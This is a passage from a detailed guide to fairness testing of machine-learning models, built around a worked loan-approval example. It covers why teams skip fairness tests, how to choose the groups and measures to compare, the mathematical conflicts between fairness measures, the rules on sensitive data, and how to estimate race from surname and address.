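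These quotations may make deadlines look more important than they are. When Boufaied and colleagues asked an open question about the challenges of applying fairness, 12 people named problems with data, including restricted access to it, and only one named time. Deadlines came up far more often in answers to a later question that mentioned them. Practitioners may take time pressure for granted and not think to list it, but the later question's wording probably explains some of the difference.

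Deadlines alone don't explain why a team drops the fairness test and keeps the accuracy test, since both have to fit into the same schedule. The team probably keeps the accuracy test because a manager or client will ask about accuracy. Deadlines therefore lead teams to skip fairness testing mostly where nobody requires it, and teams given more time might spend it on more features.

Effort plays some part too, since preparing for a fairness test takes far more work than calculating the result. Voria, Sellitto and colleagues collected 155 questionnaire responses for *Fairness-Aware Practices from Developers’ Perspective*, which covers 28 practices that researchers recommend for making models fairer, such as balancing the training data. Respondents considered all of the practices worthwhile, rated the effort as average to high and reported average use.

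"Average use" is weak evidence that teams test for fairness. The researchers split the practices among three questionnaires, so only 47 to 56 people rated each one. They also defined frequency to include practices that people were willing to adopt. Many of the practices are ordinary machine-learning techniques that a team might use for other reasons, so a developer who often balances data may never have compared results between groups.

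### Lack of training

Some practitioners think they have checked for fairness when they have only checked accuracy. One AI researcher told Boufaied and colleagues that a model for a Covid-19 dataset is fair if its accuracy is above 80%, but a model can be that accurate overall and still treat some groups unfairly. Another participant said he had not heard of fairness before, although he described it reasonably well after some discussion.

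A subtler and perhaps more common misunderstanding is that a team achieves fairness by training on balanced and representative data. Twelve of the 26 defined fairness mainly in this way. Seven described resampling or balancing their data to promote fairness, but only two or three used a measure that could show whether it had worked. Better data often helps, but a team that adds more applicants from group B to the training set won't know whether the gap in true-positive rates is now 5 points or still 15 unless it recalculates them.

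Ignorance does not seem to be the main cause, because even people with experience of fairness don't give it a high priority. In *Fairness-aware machine learning engineering*, Ferrara, Sellitto and colleagues (2023) surveyed 117 practitioners who had all worked on projects where fairness was a requirement. These practitioners still considered fairness less important than qualities such as accuracy and security. The survey cannot show how many developers know about fairness, because the researchers removed 32 people who had never worked on such a project. They also recruited through a paid online platform and included only people who described themselves as highly motivated at work.

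In their 2019 study, Holstein and colleagues deliberately approached teams whose products had already been in the news for bias. Many of the interviewees had put considerable effort into fairness, yet most of their teams had no fairness metrics to track.

There is good evidence that confusion exists, at least in small teams, but much less evidence that it is the main reason teams leave out fairness tests. Training would probably help most where a team already has group labels and calculates accuracy and precision, because the team would only need to learn to calculate those metrics for each group.

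### Fear of creating a record

A company might also prefer not to know whether its model is unfair. If a test finds a large disparity, a journalist, a regulator or a claimant's lawyer could later obtain the written results, whereas a company that never tested can say that it was unaware of the problem. However, there is hardly any direct evidence that teams skip testing for this reason.

The nearest evidence concerns other fears. When Holstein and colleagues were recruiting, their contacts often worried that talking to researchers would reveal their company's identity to the press or give away trade secrets, and many declined to take part. Some participants in the checklist study feared that pushing harder on fairness would hurt their careers. Neither group described skipping a test to avoid producing a result.

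Interviews are a poor way to find out whether teams avoid tests for this reason, though. Anyone who had done so would be unlikely to admit it on a recorded call, and the most nervous companies probably never agreed to be interviewed. Internal emails or court documents would be better evidence.

Some companies also have reason to fear skipping the test, because somebody else may be the first to find a disparity in a widely used product. Several of the 2019 interviewees said that their teams discovered serious fairness problems through customer complaints or news coverage. Fear of creating a record is a plausible cause in some companies, but the evidence so far doesn't show that it is a common one.

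### Models that affect no one in particular

Sometimes a team is right to leave fairness testing out. Much of the software that detects machinery faults or radio interference has no applicants or patients to divide into groups, and neither does the chemistry library among the open-source projects. In these cases, a fairness test would take time the team could spend checking whether the model is reliable.

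This makes the 2025 figures harder to interpret, because the 26 practitioners included people working on wireless communication, remote sensing and optical detection, and Boufaied and colleagues do not break down their counts by field. Some of the 12 who reported little or no fairness evaluation may have worked on systems where there were no people to treat unfairly. One participant who called fairness "the last priority" had earlier defined it as a model working equally well in all regions, whatever the weather or data quality, which is a sensible aim but different from avoiding discrimination as most people understand it.

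Teams can easily claim this exemption too broadly. Another participant's fairness requirement was that a model should predict traffic equally well on all types of road. The people living along those roads have protected attributes, even though the roads themselves do not. If a city used the predictions to decide where to spend money, poor results on one type of road could leave some neighbourhoods worse off. A model of crop yields or electricity demand could raise the same issue. The exemption does not apply if somebody will use the output to decide what people receive, or if people will use the system themselves, even when the inputs contain no personal data.

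A team that decides the test does not apply should therefore write down why, in a sentence or two, so that a colleague can reopen the question if somebody later uses the model for something else.

### What researchers study and what teams need

Even a team that wants to test may find that the research does not fit its product. Holstein and colleagues saw the clearest mismatch in how researchers and practitioners try to fix unfairness. Academic work had concentrated on algorithms that reduce bias for a fixed dataset, while practitioners usually tried to improve the data first. Collecting more training data was the most common approach, reported by 73% of survey respondents whose teams had tried to fix a fairness problem.

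Keeping the dataset fixed lets researchers compare methods fairly. Practitioners' preferences don't prove what works, since some teams balance their data and never measure the result. But a method that assumes data collection is finished offers little help to a developer who, like one interviewee, wants to know which schools to collect more essays from.

Teams also struggled to choose which groups and measures to use. Much of the research dealt with decisions about opportunities or resources, while many of the interviewees worked on search engines, chatbots or image captions, where the harm may be an offensive association. Some teams searched the literature for a measure and often found none that suited their product. The relevant groups could also be unfamiliar. One interviewee suggested that for software that grades essays, whether the writer is a native speaker might matter more than the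 writer's ethnic group.

In 2025, De Souza Santos and colleagues still found a wide gap between research and practice in fairness testing. Researchers have developed separate tests for the data, the learning algorithm, the trained model and the surrounding software, along with many formal definitions of fairness. Staff at the company mostly adapted general testing methods to the data and the model, and they had no clear guidelines for applying the definitions. The incentives of researchers and practitioners may help to sustain this gap. According to Boufaied and colleagues, Rakova and colleagues found that researchers may disapprove of methods that work in industry.

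Fairness research fits some products better than others. A team testing a chatbot may have to invent its own measure, but a lender can use standard measures for comparing groups, because loan approval has a clear favourable decision and is close to the kind of problem researchers have studied most. If a lender skips the test, the reason is more likely that nobody required it than that suitable measures were lacking.

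## Choosing the groups, outcomes and measures to test

A fairness requirement can be tested only if it specifies which people to compare, what treatment to measure and how large a difference would be unfair. A lender's policy that "applicants must be treated fairly" specifies none of these. A testable version would be "Among applicants who would repay, the approval rate for group B is at most 5 percentage points below the rate for group A." To write this version, a team has to decide whom the model could harm, which groups to compare, what counts as the correct outcome and which measure fits the harm. Developers do not arrive at the same choices on their own. The definitions and measures that Boufaied and colleagues recorded varied widely from project to project.

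Teams find these choices hard even with help. For *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (2021), a follow-up to the 2020 checklist study, Madaio, Egede and colleagues worked with 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies. Seven of the teams spent two 90-minute workshops designing a disaggregated evaluation of their own product, following steps adapted from Barocas and colleagues. The workshops were two to six weeks apart, and none of the teams discussed the design in between, although the researchers had encouraged them to continue it. Six of the seven teams worked on language products such as chatbots and text prediction, so the findings may not apply to lending. The researchers recruited partly through message boards about AI fairness, which suggests that these teams were more interested in the subject than most.

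### Whom the model could harm

A model that makes yes-or-no decisions can be wrong in two ways, which usually harm different people. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition system that controls the door to a workplace. If it admits a stranger, the employer may lose property. If it refuses an employee, that person can't get to work and may feel singled out. In lending, a wrongly refused applicant goes without a loan, while a wrongful approval costs the lender money and can also leave the borrower with a debt they can't pay and a damaged credit record.

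One workshop team building a fraud detector for money-transfer companies had already had a long dispute about how strict the model should be. The fraud specialists wanted it as strict as possible, while the business side wanted to flag fewer clients. A team member recalled that the dispute "came close to becoming a literal fight". The team eventually got both sides to meet, but the meeting did not include anyone whose transfers the model might wrongly flag. The meeting also covered only overall performance, so the team could not later choose a fairness measure without going back to the same parties. Its manager thought that the customer, meaning the money-transfer company, defines the best metric.

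A team can avoid some of this by listing each type of error and who bears it before anyone proposes a measure. For a loan model, the list takes a few minutes to write, and it will show whether the people who bear an error have had any say.

### Which groups to compare

The protected attributes in the law that applies to the product give a starting list of groups to test. Barocas and colleagues note that well-known evaluations have mostly focused on a few already disadvantaged groups, because a disparity may add to existing injustices.

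In the workshops, every team identified more affected people than one evaluation could cover, and teams argued most about whom to put first. Participants suggested ranking groups by the severity of the harm, by how easily the team could get data or fix the problem, by the risk of bad publicity, and by the importance of the market. Only severity has much to do with fairness, and the teams mostly had to guess at it because they had no regular way to consult the people affected. One participant mentioned British English as a quick fix, but Madaio and colleagues point out that British English speakers are unlikely to get especially bad service. Some participants wanted to multiply severity by the number of users, but this can rank a severe harm to a small group below a mild harm to a large one.

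Some participants wanted their company to supply a list of groups that every team had to consider. Madaio and colleagues are sceptical, because the commercial priorities that shaped the teams' choices could also shape the company's list. A company could reduce that risk by having outsiders review the list, though the study did not test this.

Combining two sexes, three age bands and five racial groups gives 30 subgroups, many of which will contain too few people to measure a rate reliably. Barocas and colleagues distinguish between confirmatory evaluations, which test a hypothesis stated in advance, and exploratory ones, which look for problems without trying to prove them. A release test should be closer to a confirmatory evaluation, with a short list of groups fixed beforehand. The team can then search the other combinations separately and add any group the model seems to serve badly to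 the next round of testing.

The team also has to decide how to handle other differences between the groups. In one NIST evaluation, face-recognition systems failed to match two photographs of the same person more often for Asian people than for Black or white people, but this may have been because the time between the photographs differed between groups. In the lender's case, applicants in group B might ask for larger loans, which the model refuses more often. Comparing applicants who ask for similar amounts would show how much of the gap between the groups is explained by loan size.

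Testing at only one value of such a factor is risky. For example, poor lighting affects face detection more for people with darker skin, so a test in good light would miss the problem. An adjusted comparison also shouldn't replace the simple one, which shows how many creditworthy people in group B are refused a loan. The adjusted comparison helps explain why they are refused.

### What counts as the correct outcome

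Most fairness measures rely on a record of who merited the decision. If the record is wrong, an unfair model can pass. A well-known case is a commercial program that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The program predicted each patient's medical costs, which its manufacturer used as a stand-in for need for care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the program's scores with the later costs and health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile for extra care.

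| At the same risk score | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly cost, median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average yearly cost, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic conditions, 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The algorithm would have passed a fairness test that used cost as the outcome, since Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. But it would have failed a test that used health, because at the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. The results differ because Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute this to barriers such as poorer access to care and lower trust in the health system. Leaving race out of the algorithm's inputs did not prevent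 the disparity.

The researchers then trained new models on different outcomes. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions. People usually quote a larger figure from this study, that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. That estimate comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally sick. The 26.7% is probably a better guide to what a developer could achieve by changing the outcome, because it comes from a trained model's predictions.

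Doctors who reviewed the scores corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of the people enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores.

Obermeyer hoped that manufacturers would run "a basic set of audits" before a product reaches patients, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. Those audits have to test against the purpose of the decision, which here was to help the sickest patients, because an audit against the program's own target would have found almost nothing wrong. Chronic conditions are an imperfect measure of how sick patients are, since someone who rarely sees a doctor will have fewer diagnoses. The finding is stronger because Black patients also had worse blood pressure and laboratory results than White patients with the same score.

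A lender faces a similar choice, since "would repay" could mean never missing a payment, not defaulting within two years or eventually paying in full. If the lender used to charge group B higher interest, more of the group's members would have defaulted as a result, and the records would make the group look less creditworthy than it is. *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) gives another example. If employers discriminate against disabled people, those people will find it harder to repay a loan, and a comparison limited to people who did repay will not capture the unfairness.

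Pfohl and colleagues show that equal performance is an unreliable sign of fairness even when the data accurately reflect a population with real disparities. Barocas and colleagues add that the results will be meaningless if the outcomes contain errors and nobody can tell how many or what kind. When several outcomes are defensible, the lender can test against each and see whether the conclusion changes. If it trusts none of them, it can still compare selection rates, which do not depend on outcomes.

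### The measures and their formulas

In the formulas below, *D* = 1 means the model approves the applicant, *Y* = 1 means the applicant would repay, and *G* is the applicant's group. The vertical bar means "among", so P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *G* = B) is the share approved among group B applicants who would repay.

Four of the measures can be computed from the counts in the loan table:

- Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires equal selection rates: P(*D* = 1 | *G* = A) = P(*D* = 1 | *G* = B). The model approves 62% of group A and 45% of group B, a gap of 17 points.
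- Equal opportunity requires equal true-positive rates: P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *G* = A) = P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *G* = B). The rates are 90% and 75%, a gap of 15 points.
- Equalised odds requires equal true-positive rates and also equal false-positive rates: P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 0, *G* = A) = P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 0, *G* = B). The false-positive rates are 20% and 15%, a gap of 5 points.
- Equal precision, also called predictive parity, requires that approved applicants be equally likely to repay: P(*Y* = 1 | *D* = 1, *G* = A) = P(*Y* = 1 | *D* = 1, *G* = B). Precision is 87.1% and 83.3%, a gap of 3.8 points.

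*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced equal opportunity and equalised odds. A model that satisfies equalised odds always satisfies equal opportunity, but the reverse is not true (*Fairness Metrics*, 2020).

The loan model fails all four measures if the lender requires exact equality. With a limit of 5 points, it fails on selection rates and true-positive rates but passes on false-positive rates and precision. The lender should therefore choose both its measure and its limit before it sees the results.

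The measures can even suggest opposite remedies. The lender might conclude from group B's lower precision that it approves too many people in that group. But if it tightened its approvals, it would refuse even more of the group's creditworthy applicants, whom it already refuses two and a half times as often as group A's.

Calibration applies to a model that gives a score *S*, such as an estimated chance of repayment, instead of a decision. It requires that people with the same score be equally likely to repay, whatever their group: P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, *G* = A) = P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, *G* = B) for every score *s*. A stricter version also requires the score to match the actual repayment rate, so that 80% of the people who score 80% repay. The loan table lists decisions, not scores, so it cannot be used to check calibration.

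Calibrated scores can still produce unequal precision. Suppose the lender approves everyone who scores above 70%. If most approved applicants in group A score about 90% and most in group B about 75%, a larger share of group A's approved applicants will repay, even though a given score means the same chance of repayment in both groups.

Individual fairness requires similar people to receive similar results. It can be written as |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x′*)| ≤ *d*(*x*, *x′*), where *f* is the score and *d* measures how much applicants *x* and *x′* differ in the ways that should matter. Kusner and Loftus consider it hard to use because there is no agreed definition of "similar", and past discrimination may have distorted the data people would use to define it.

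Counterfactual fairness requires that an applicant would have received the same decision if they had belonged to the other group. Formally, P(*D*<sub>A</sub> = 1 | *x*, *g*) = P(*D*<sub>B</sub> = 1 | *x*, *g*), where *x* is the applicant's characteristics, *g* is their actual group, and *D*<sub>A</sub> and *D*<sub>B</sub> are the decisions they would have received as a member of group A or group B. The calculation needs a causal model because belonging to another group might also have changed the applicant's income or address. Developers generally can't identify the right model from data alone.

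A counterfactual test, which changes only a signal such as the applicant's name, is much easier to run. But Kusner and Loftus warn that such tests can underestimate discrimination, because a name is only a small part of what group membership involves.

### The four-fifths rule and the choice between ratios and differences

Strict demographic parity is rare in practice, and the best-known relaxed version is the four-fifths rule of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). It flags any group whose selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's. In the loan example, 80% of 62% is 49.6%, so the rule flags group B's 45%. To pass, the lender would have to approve 992 of the group's 2,000 applicants instead of 900. The rule was written for employment, so for a lender it is only a convenient benchmark.

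The rule's official status is also changing. It is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. The federal personnel office dropped the guidelines from its own regulations on July 31, 2026, after a Justice Department opinion that their framework conflicts with the main law on job discrimination, according to NT Lakis' *OPM removes Uniform Guidelines references from federal hiring regulations*. In October, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to rescind the guidelines for review. The National Law Review reported that the government's agenda gave January 2027 as the projected effective date. Employers can still calculate the ratio even if the guidelines are rescinded.

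An 80% threshold can be misleading for other measures. In the loan example, the ratio of the true-positive rates is 0.83, which looks acceptable, but the rates of wrongful refusal are 25% and 10%. Barocas and colleagues recommend reporting error rates in such cases because they relate directly to the harm. If the rate of wrongful refusals doubles, so does the number of people harmed. Ratios can also exaggerate small differences, since error rates of 0.2% and 0.1% differ by a factor of two. Reporting both groups' rates along with the ratio or difference is safest.

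### Why the measures conflict

If the lender improves the model until group B matches group A's true-positive rate (TPR) of 90% and false-positive rate (FPR) of 20%, precision will still differ between the two groups.

To see why, take a group with base rate *p*. A share *p* of its members would repay, and the model approves TPR of them, so correct approvals make up *p* × TPR of the group. The other 1 − *p* would not repay, and the model approves FPR of them. Precision is the correct approvals divided by all approvals:

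precision = *p* × TPR / (*p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR)

Precision is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.08), or 87.1%, for group A and 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or 81.8%, for group B. The model now satisfies equalised odds, but the gap in precision has grown from 3.8 points to 5.3. To match group A's precision with a true-positive rate of 90%, the model would need a false-positive rate of 13.3% in group B, which would break equalised odds again. The lender can't have both equalised odds and equal precision as long as the base rates differ and the model makes any wrongful approvals.

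*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses a rearranged version of this formula to explain a dispute over COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Here a "positive" is a high-risk rating, so a false positive harms the defendant. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to receive a high-risk rating. The program's developer, Northpointe, answered that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Both claims were correct, because with this difference in reoffending, equal precision made unequal error rates unavoidable.

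Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They considered three conditions: the strict version of calibration, equal average scores across groups for people who merit the decision, and equal average scores across groups for those who do not. A model can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or its predictions are perfect.

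The loan example shows why. Calibration makes the average score in each group equal to its base rate, which is 0.6 in group A and 0.5 in group B. Let *x* be the average score of people who would repay and *y* the average score of those who would not. If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, then

0.6*x* + 0.4*y* = 0.6

0.5*x* + 0.5*y* = 0.5

The only solution is *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, so every repayer must score 100% and everyone else 0%. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and would have many other solutions. The proof does not depend on how anyone produces the scores, so it also applies to human judgement.

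These theorems rule out exact equality, but the gap can be small when base rates are close. If group B had a base rate of 55% and the same error rates as group A, its precision would be 84.6%, only 2.5 points below group A's. With a base rate of 20%, its precision would be 53%. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a model can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. A team should therefore compare base rates before deciding it must give up one measure for another.

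Demographic parity conflicts with accuracy more obviously. To approve 62% of group B, the lender would have to lend to 1,240 people, and at most 1,000 of them would repay. A perfect model would approve 60% of group A and 50% of group B. It would fail strict demographic parity but pass the four-fifths rule with a ratio of 0.83.

### Choosing a measure by who bears the error

The most useful guide for deciding which measure to give up is the earlier list of errors and the people they harm, since the choice does not follow from the mathematics.

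| Main concern | Measure |
|---|---|
| The model turns away people who merit the decision | Equal opportunity |
| Both kinds of error hurt people in the groups | Equalised odds |
| A flag such as "likely fraud" should be equally reliable for each group | Equal precision |
| A person reads the score as a probability and then decides | Calibration |
| The outcome record is unreliable, or a law or policy calls for similar selection rates | Demographic parity or the four-fifths rule |

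Equal opportunity is the natural first choice for the loan model because a wrongful refusal harms the applicant, who has little power to correct it. *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) also recommends it where wrongful refusals are a greater fairness concern than wrongful approvals. The case is weaker for high-interest loans that can ruin a borrower, because equal opportunity would not detect whether the model wrongly approved far more people in one group. For these loans, the lender should use equalised odds.

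Calibration matters most when a person makes the final decision. If applicants with a score of 70% are less likely to repay in one group than in another, a loan officer who notices has a reason to treat the groups differently. Chouldechova considers demographic parity better suited to hiring and admissions than to criminal justice, because organisations may want or be required to admit groups in equal proportion.

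The choice of measure also affects profit. Hardt, Price and Srebro used 301,536 credit scores from 2003 to estimate how much of the maximum profit a lender would keep under different rules. A single cut-off for everyone kept 99.3%, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalised odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. These estimates come from one old dataset, and the last three assume exact equality. A rule that allowed a gap of 5 points would presumably reduce profit less. The results give a lender a commercial reason to prefer equal opportunity to equalised odds or demographic parity, which is worth stating openly because it is not an argument about fairness.

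Most of the workshop teams had no standard measure, so they had to define good performance before they could compare it between groups. One text-prediction team usually counted how often people accepted its suggestions, but a product manager there said that "usage is not a success metric". People may accept a poor suggestion to save time, for example. The team created a measure of output quality that included how bad the worst failures were. Four of the seven teams had trouble agreeing whether to use new measures like this or their usual ones.

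### Writing the test

The lender can now replace its policy with a test that a model can fail: "Among test-set applicants who would repay in full, the model's approval rate for each listed group is at most 5 percentage points below the highest group's rate." The team should record the list of groups, its reason for choosing this measure, and why it believes the repayment records mean the same thing for every group. The health-care program would have benefited most from the last item.

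The lender should still calculate the other measures each time, even though only one decides whether the model passes. If the team closes the gap in true-positive rates by approving many more people in group B who cannot repay, the problem will show up in the false-positive rate and precision.

A team can make its first calculation before settling all of this. Several workshop teams said that managers wanted evidence of a disparity before they would pay for an evaluation, but only an evaluation could provide that evidence. A team that already has outcomes and group labels for some past cases can get initial evidence from a rough exploratory comparison. This would not be enough to approve a model, but a 15-point gap would be a strong argument for a proper test.

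## Obtaining data on group membership

The lender's test compares approval rates for groups A and B, so it requires knowing each applicant's group, which many teams don't. Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2020), in *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, interviewed 38 people involved with algorithmic fairness at 26 organisations, mostly technology companies in the US. Almost all said access to demographic data was a significant barrier. Their companies usually had data on customers' gender and age, but few outside hiring, health care and parts of finance had data on race, so most did not try to test for racial bias.

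### Why teams lack the data

The law only partly explains why development teams often lack data on group membership. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to data on matters such as ethnic origin, religion and health. Few of the people Andrus and colleagues interviewed thought it ruled out such data entirely, but the interviewees' legal and privacy teams mostly preferred to avoid the risk. Companies also worried about how a question on race would look to users who already distrusted them.

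In less regulated fields, some interviewees feared legal liability if they found discrimination and had no clear plan to fix it. This is more direct evidence than the studies of skipped tests that companies fear creating a record of a problem, although it comes from the same kind of interview. Companies that sell models to other businesses often can't get the data because their customers hold them and don't share them.

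### What the law allows

The EU changed its rules in July 2026. Its AI Act had already let providers, the companies that develop a system, process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only for high-risk systems, a category that includes credit scoring and hiring. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, replaces that provision with a new Article 4a. It extends the permission to deployers, the organisations that use a system, and to AI systems and models that are not high-risk. The processing must be strictly necessary, the GDPR still applies, and the company must meet six conditions:

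- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- The company limits re-use of the data and protects them with measures such as pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
- Only authorised people have access, and the company documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or has access to them.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
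- Its records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not do.

A lender can rely on Article 4a now, although the AI Act's main requirements for credit scoring apply only from 2 December 2027. The article does not require deployers to look for bias, nor does it require anyone to look for bias in systems outside the high-risk category. The deletion condition makes routine testing harder, because a lender that retrains its model every few months needs group labels each time and may have to collect new ones after correcting a bias.

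More changes may follow. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reported that on 21 October EU member states agreed their negotiating position on a separate package of data rules, which is not yet law.

Article 4a does not apply in the UK. The Data Protection Act 2018, as passed, lets organisations process data on ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor equality of opportunity or treatment, but not to make decisions about a particular person. Andrus and colleagues also cite guidance from the UK Information Commissioner's Office that the GDPR does not prohibit collecting sensitive attributes to detect bias.

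US rules on collecting this data depend on the sector. Mortgage lenders must collect applicants' race, while other lenders mostly may not. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) cites an exception in the federal credit regulation that allows a lender to invite applicants to state their race voluntarily if it tells them that the answer will not affect the decision and that it collects the information only to check compliance. Employers commonly have data on gender and race from the forms they file with the EEOC. These accounts date from 2018 and 2020, and federal policy on discrimination has been changing, so a lender should check the current regulation before relying on the exception.

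### Sources of group labels

The best labels are usually those that people gave about themselves, knowing what they were for, but few people answer. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 6% of LinkedIn's US members have stated their race in a voluntary survey. At that rate, the lender would have labels for about 60 creditworthy people from group B, which is a small sample. Those who answer may also differ from those who do not, as LinkedIn's respondents measurably do.

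Lack of trust seems to be a large part of the problem. When one social media team asked users whether they would share more about themselves, the consensus was no, because they suspected the company would use the answers to decide what not to show them. Andrus and colleagues suggest presenting the request as something like a donation, as health-care staff do, though they did not test whether this raises response rates.

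If asking people directly fails, another organisation or department may already hold the data. Hospitals often record race for treatment, and some vendors of hiring software get reliable labels from their clients. A lender that also sells mortgages holds race data for its mortgage customers. Linking records introduces matching errors and covers only people who appear in both datasets. It also uses the data for a purpose those people may not have expected, so it intrudes on their privacy more than asking them directly would.

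A company can also pay a panel of volunteers to try the product and state their group. Some of the companies in the interviews had collected race this way, with informed consent and strict legal review. Little privacy is lost because the panel is small and its members are willing. Panels work much better for a speech recogniser than for a loan model. Anyone can test a speech recogniser in a few minutes, but a panel member who never took out a loan has no repayment record.

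Annotators are people who label data by looking at it, for example by judging skin tone in photographs. Their guesses are the better measure when the harm depends on how others perceive someone, as when hosts or employers react to a profile picture. Otherwise the guesses add error, and the people in the photographs usually have not agreed to be labeled.

Even modest labeling error can distort the measured gap when one group is much larger than the other. Suppose annotators assign the wrong group to a random 10% of the creditworthy applicants in each group. The 1,380 people they label as group B would include 480 from group A, and the measured gap in true-positive rates would fall from 15 points to 9.4. A true gap of 7.9 points would measure just under 5, so the model would pass.

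### Inferring race from surname and address

Inferring group membership statistically is a last resort, but it is often the only option for race in the US. The standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates race by combining census data on surnames and on where people live. US financial institutions use it because their regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, used it. Chen and colleagues note that it supported a $98 million fine against an auto lender.

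For a surname *s* and a location *g*, the probability that a person belongs to group *r* is

P(*r* | *s*, *g*) = P(*r* | *s*) × P(*g* | *r*) / (the sum of the same product over all groups)

Real applications use six racial and ethnic categories. With two groups and an invented surname, Varden, the steps are:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people named Varden who belong to the group | 60% | 40% |
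| Share of the group's national population living in this postcode | 0.01% | 0.06% |
| Product of the two | 0.00006 | 0.00024 |
| Product divided by the total, 0.0003 | 20% | 80% |

The surname alone suggests group A. But members of group B are six times as likely as members of group A to live in this postcode, so the combined estimate is 80% for group B. If only 4% of people named Tolley belong to group B, the same calculation gives a Tolley in this postcode a 20% chance of belonging to group B.

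The method assumes that surname and location are unrelated within a group, which fails when the group is broad. For example, McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023) note in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* that Asian Americans named Gupta are more likely than other Asian Americans to live in the eastern US. *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) addresses this by adding voter-file data on where surnames occur. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) also points out that the census often undercounts minority groups and that its surname files omit many of their rarer surnames.

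### How errors shrink or inflate a gap

A team can assign each person to their most likely group (thresholding) or count each person partly in every group according to the probabilities of membership (weighting). Either method can produce an inaccurate estimate of the disparity, even when the probabilities are accurate.

Suppose the postcode has 100 creditworthy applicants named Tolley, 80 of them from group A, and 100 named Varden, 80 of them from group B. The model approves 90% of group A and 75% of group B, or 87 Tolleys and 78 Vardens. With thresholding, every Tolley is counted as group A and every Varden as group B, so the estimated gap is 9 points. With weighting, the estimated approval rate is 0.8 × 87% + 0.2 × 78%, or 85.2%, for group A and 79.8% for group B. That gap is 5.4 points, barely above the lender's limit, although the true gap is 15 points.

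Chen and colleagues constructed two examples in which thresholding has the opposite effect. Each has a rich neighbourhood with 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and a poor one with the numbers reversed. Neighbourhood is the only clue to group membership.

| Gap in approval rates, in points | True | Thresholding | Weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolleys and Vardens | 15 | 9 | 5.4 |
| Lender approves everyone in the rich area and nobody in the poor one | 40 | 100 | 40 |
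| Lender approves 70% of group A and 80% of group B in the rich area, 20% and 30% in the poor one | 10 | 46 | 18.4 |

Thresholding exaggerates the gap in these neighbourhoods because it counts successful members of group B as group A and unsuccessful members of group A as group B. When group membership was inferred from location alone in about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, thresholding overstated the gaps for Black and Hispanic applicants, while weighting understated them. The result also depended on the cut-off. Raising it from 50% to 90% increased the share of people left unclassified from 6.5% to 63%.

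The error from weighting is easier to predict. With many applicants, it approaches

estimated rate − true rate = −E[Cov(*D*, *B* | *Z*)] / P(*B*)

where *D* is 1 for an approved applicant, *B* is 1 for a member of group B, and *Z* is the surname and location. The covariance is negative if members of group B do worse than group A applicants with the same surname and address. Weighting then makes group B's rate look too high. In the Varden example, the covariance is 0.8 × 0.2 × (0.75 − 0.90), or −0.024, for both surnames. Dividing by group B's share, 0.5, gives an error of 4.8 points, which is exactly how 75% became 79.8%.

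So weighting tends to hide disparities between otherwise similar people, which are the ones a fairness test most needs to find. Passing a weighted test by a small margin is therefore weak evidence that a lender's decisions are fair.

### Correcting or bounding the error

McCartan and colleagues developed a correction called BIRDiE. It assumes that people of the same race in the same place have the same chance of the outcome whatever their surname. Differences between surnames then come only from their racial mix. If *a* and *b* are the approval rates of the two groups, the Tolleys and Vardens give

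0.8*a* + 0.2*b* = 0.87

0.2*a* + 0.8*b* = 0.78

and the solution is the true rates, 90% and 75%. The actual method fits a statistical model to thousands of surnames.

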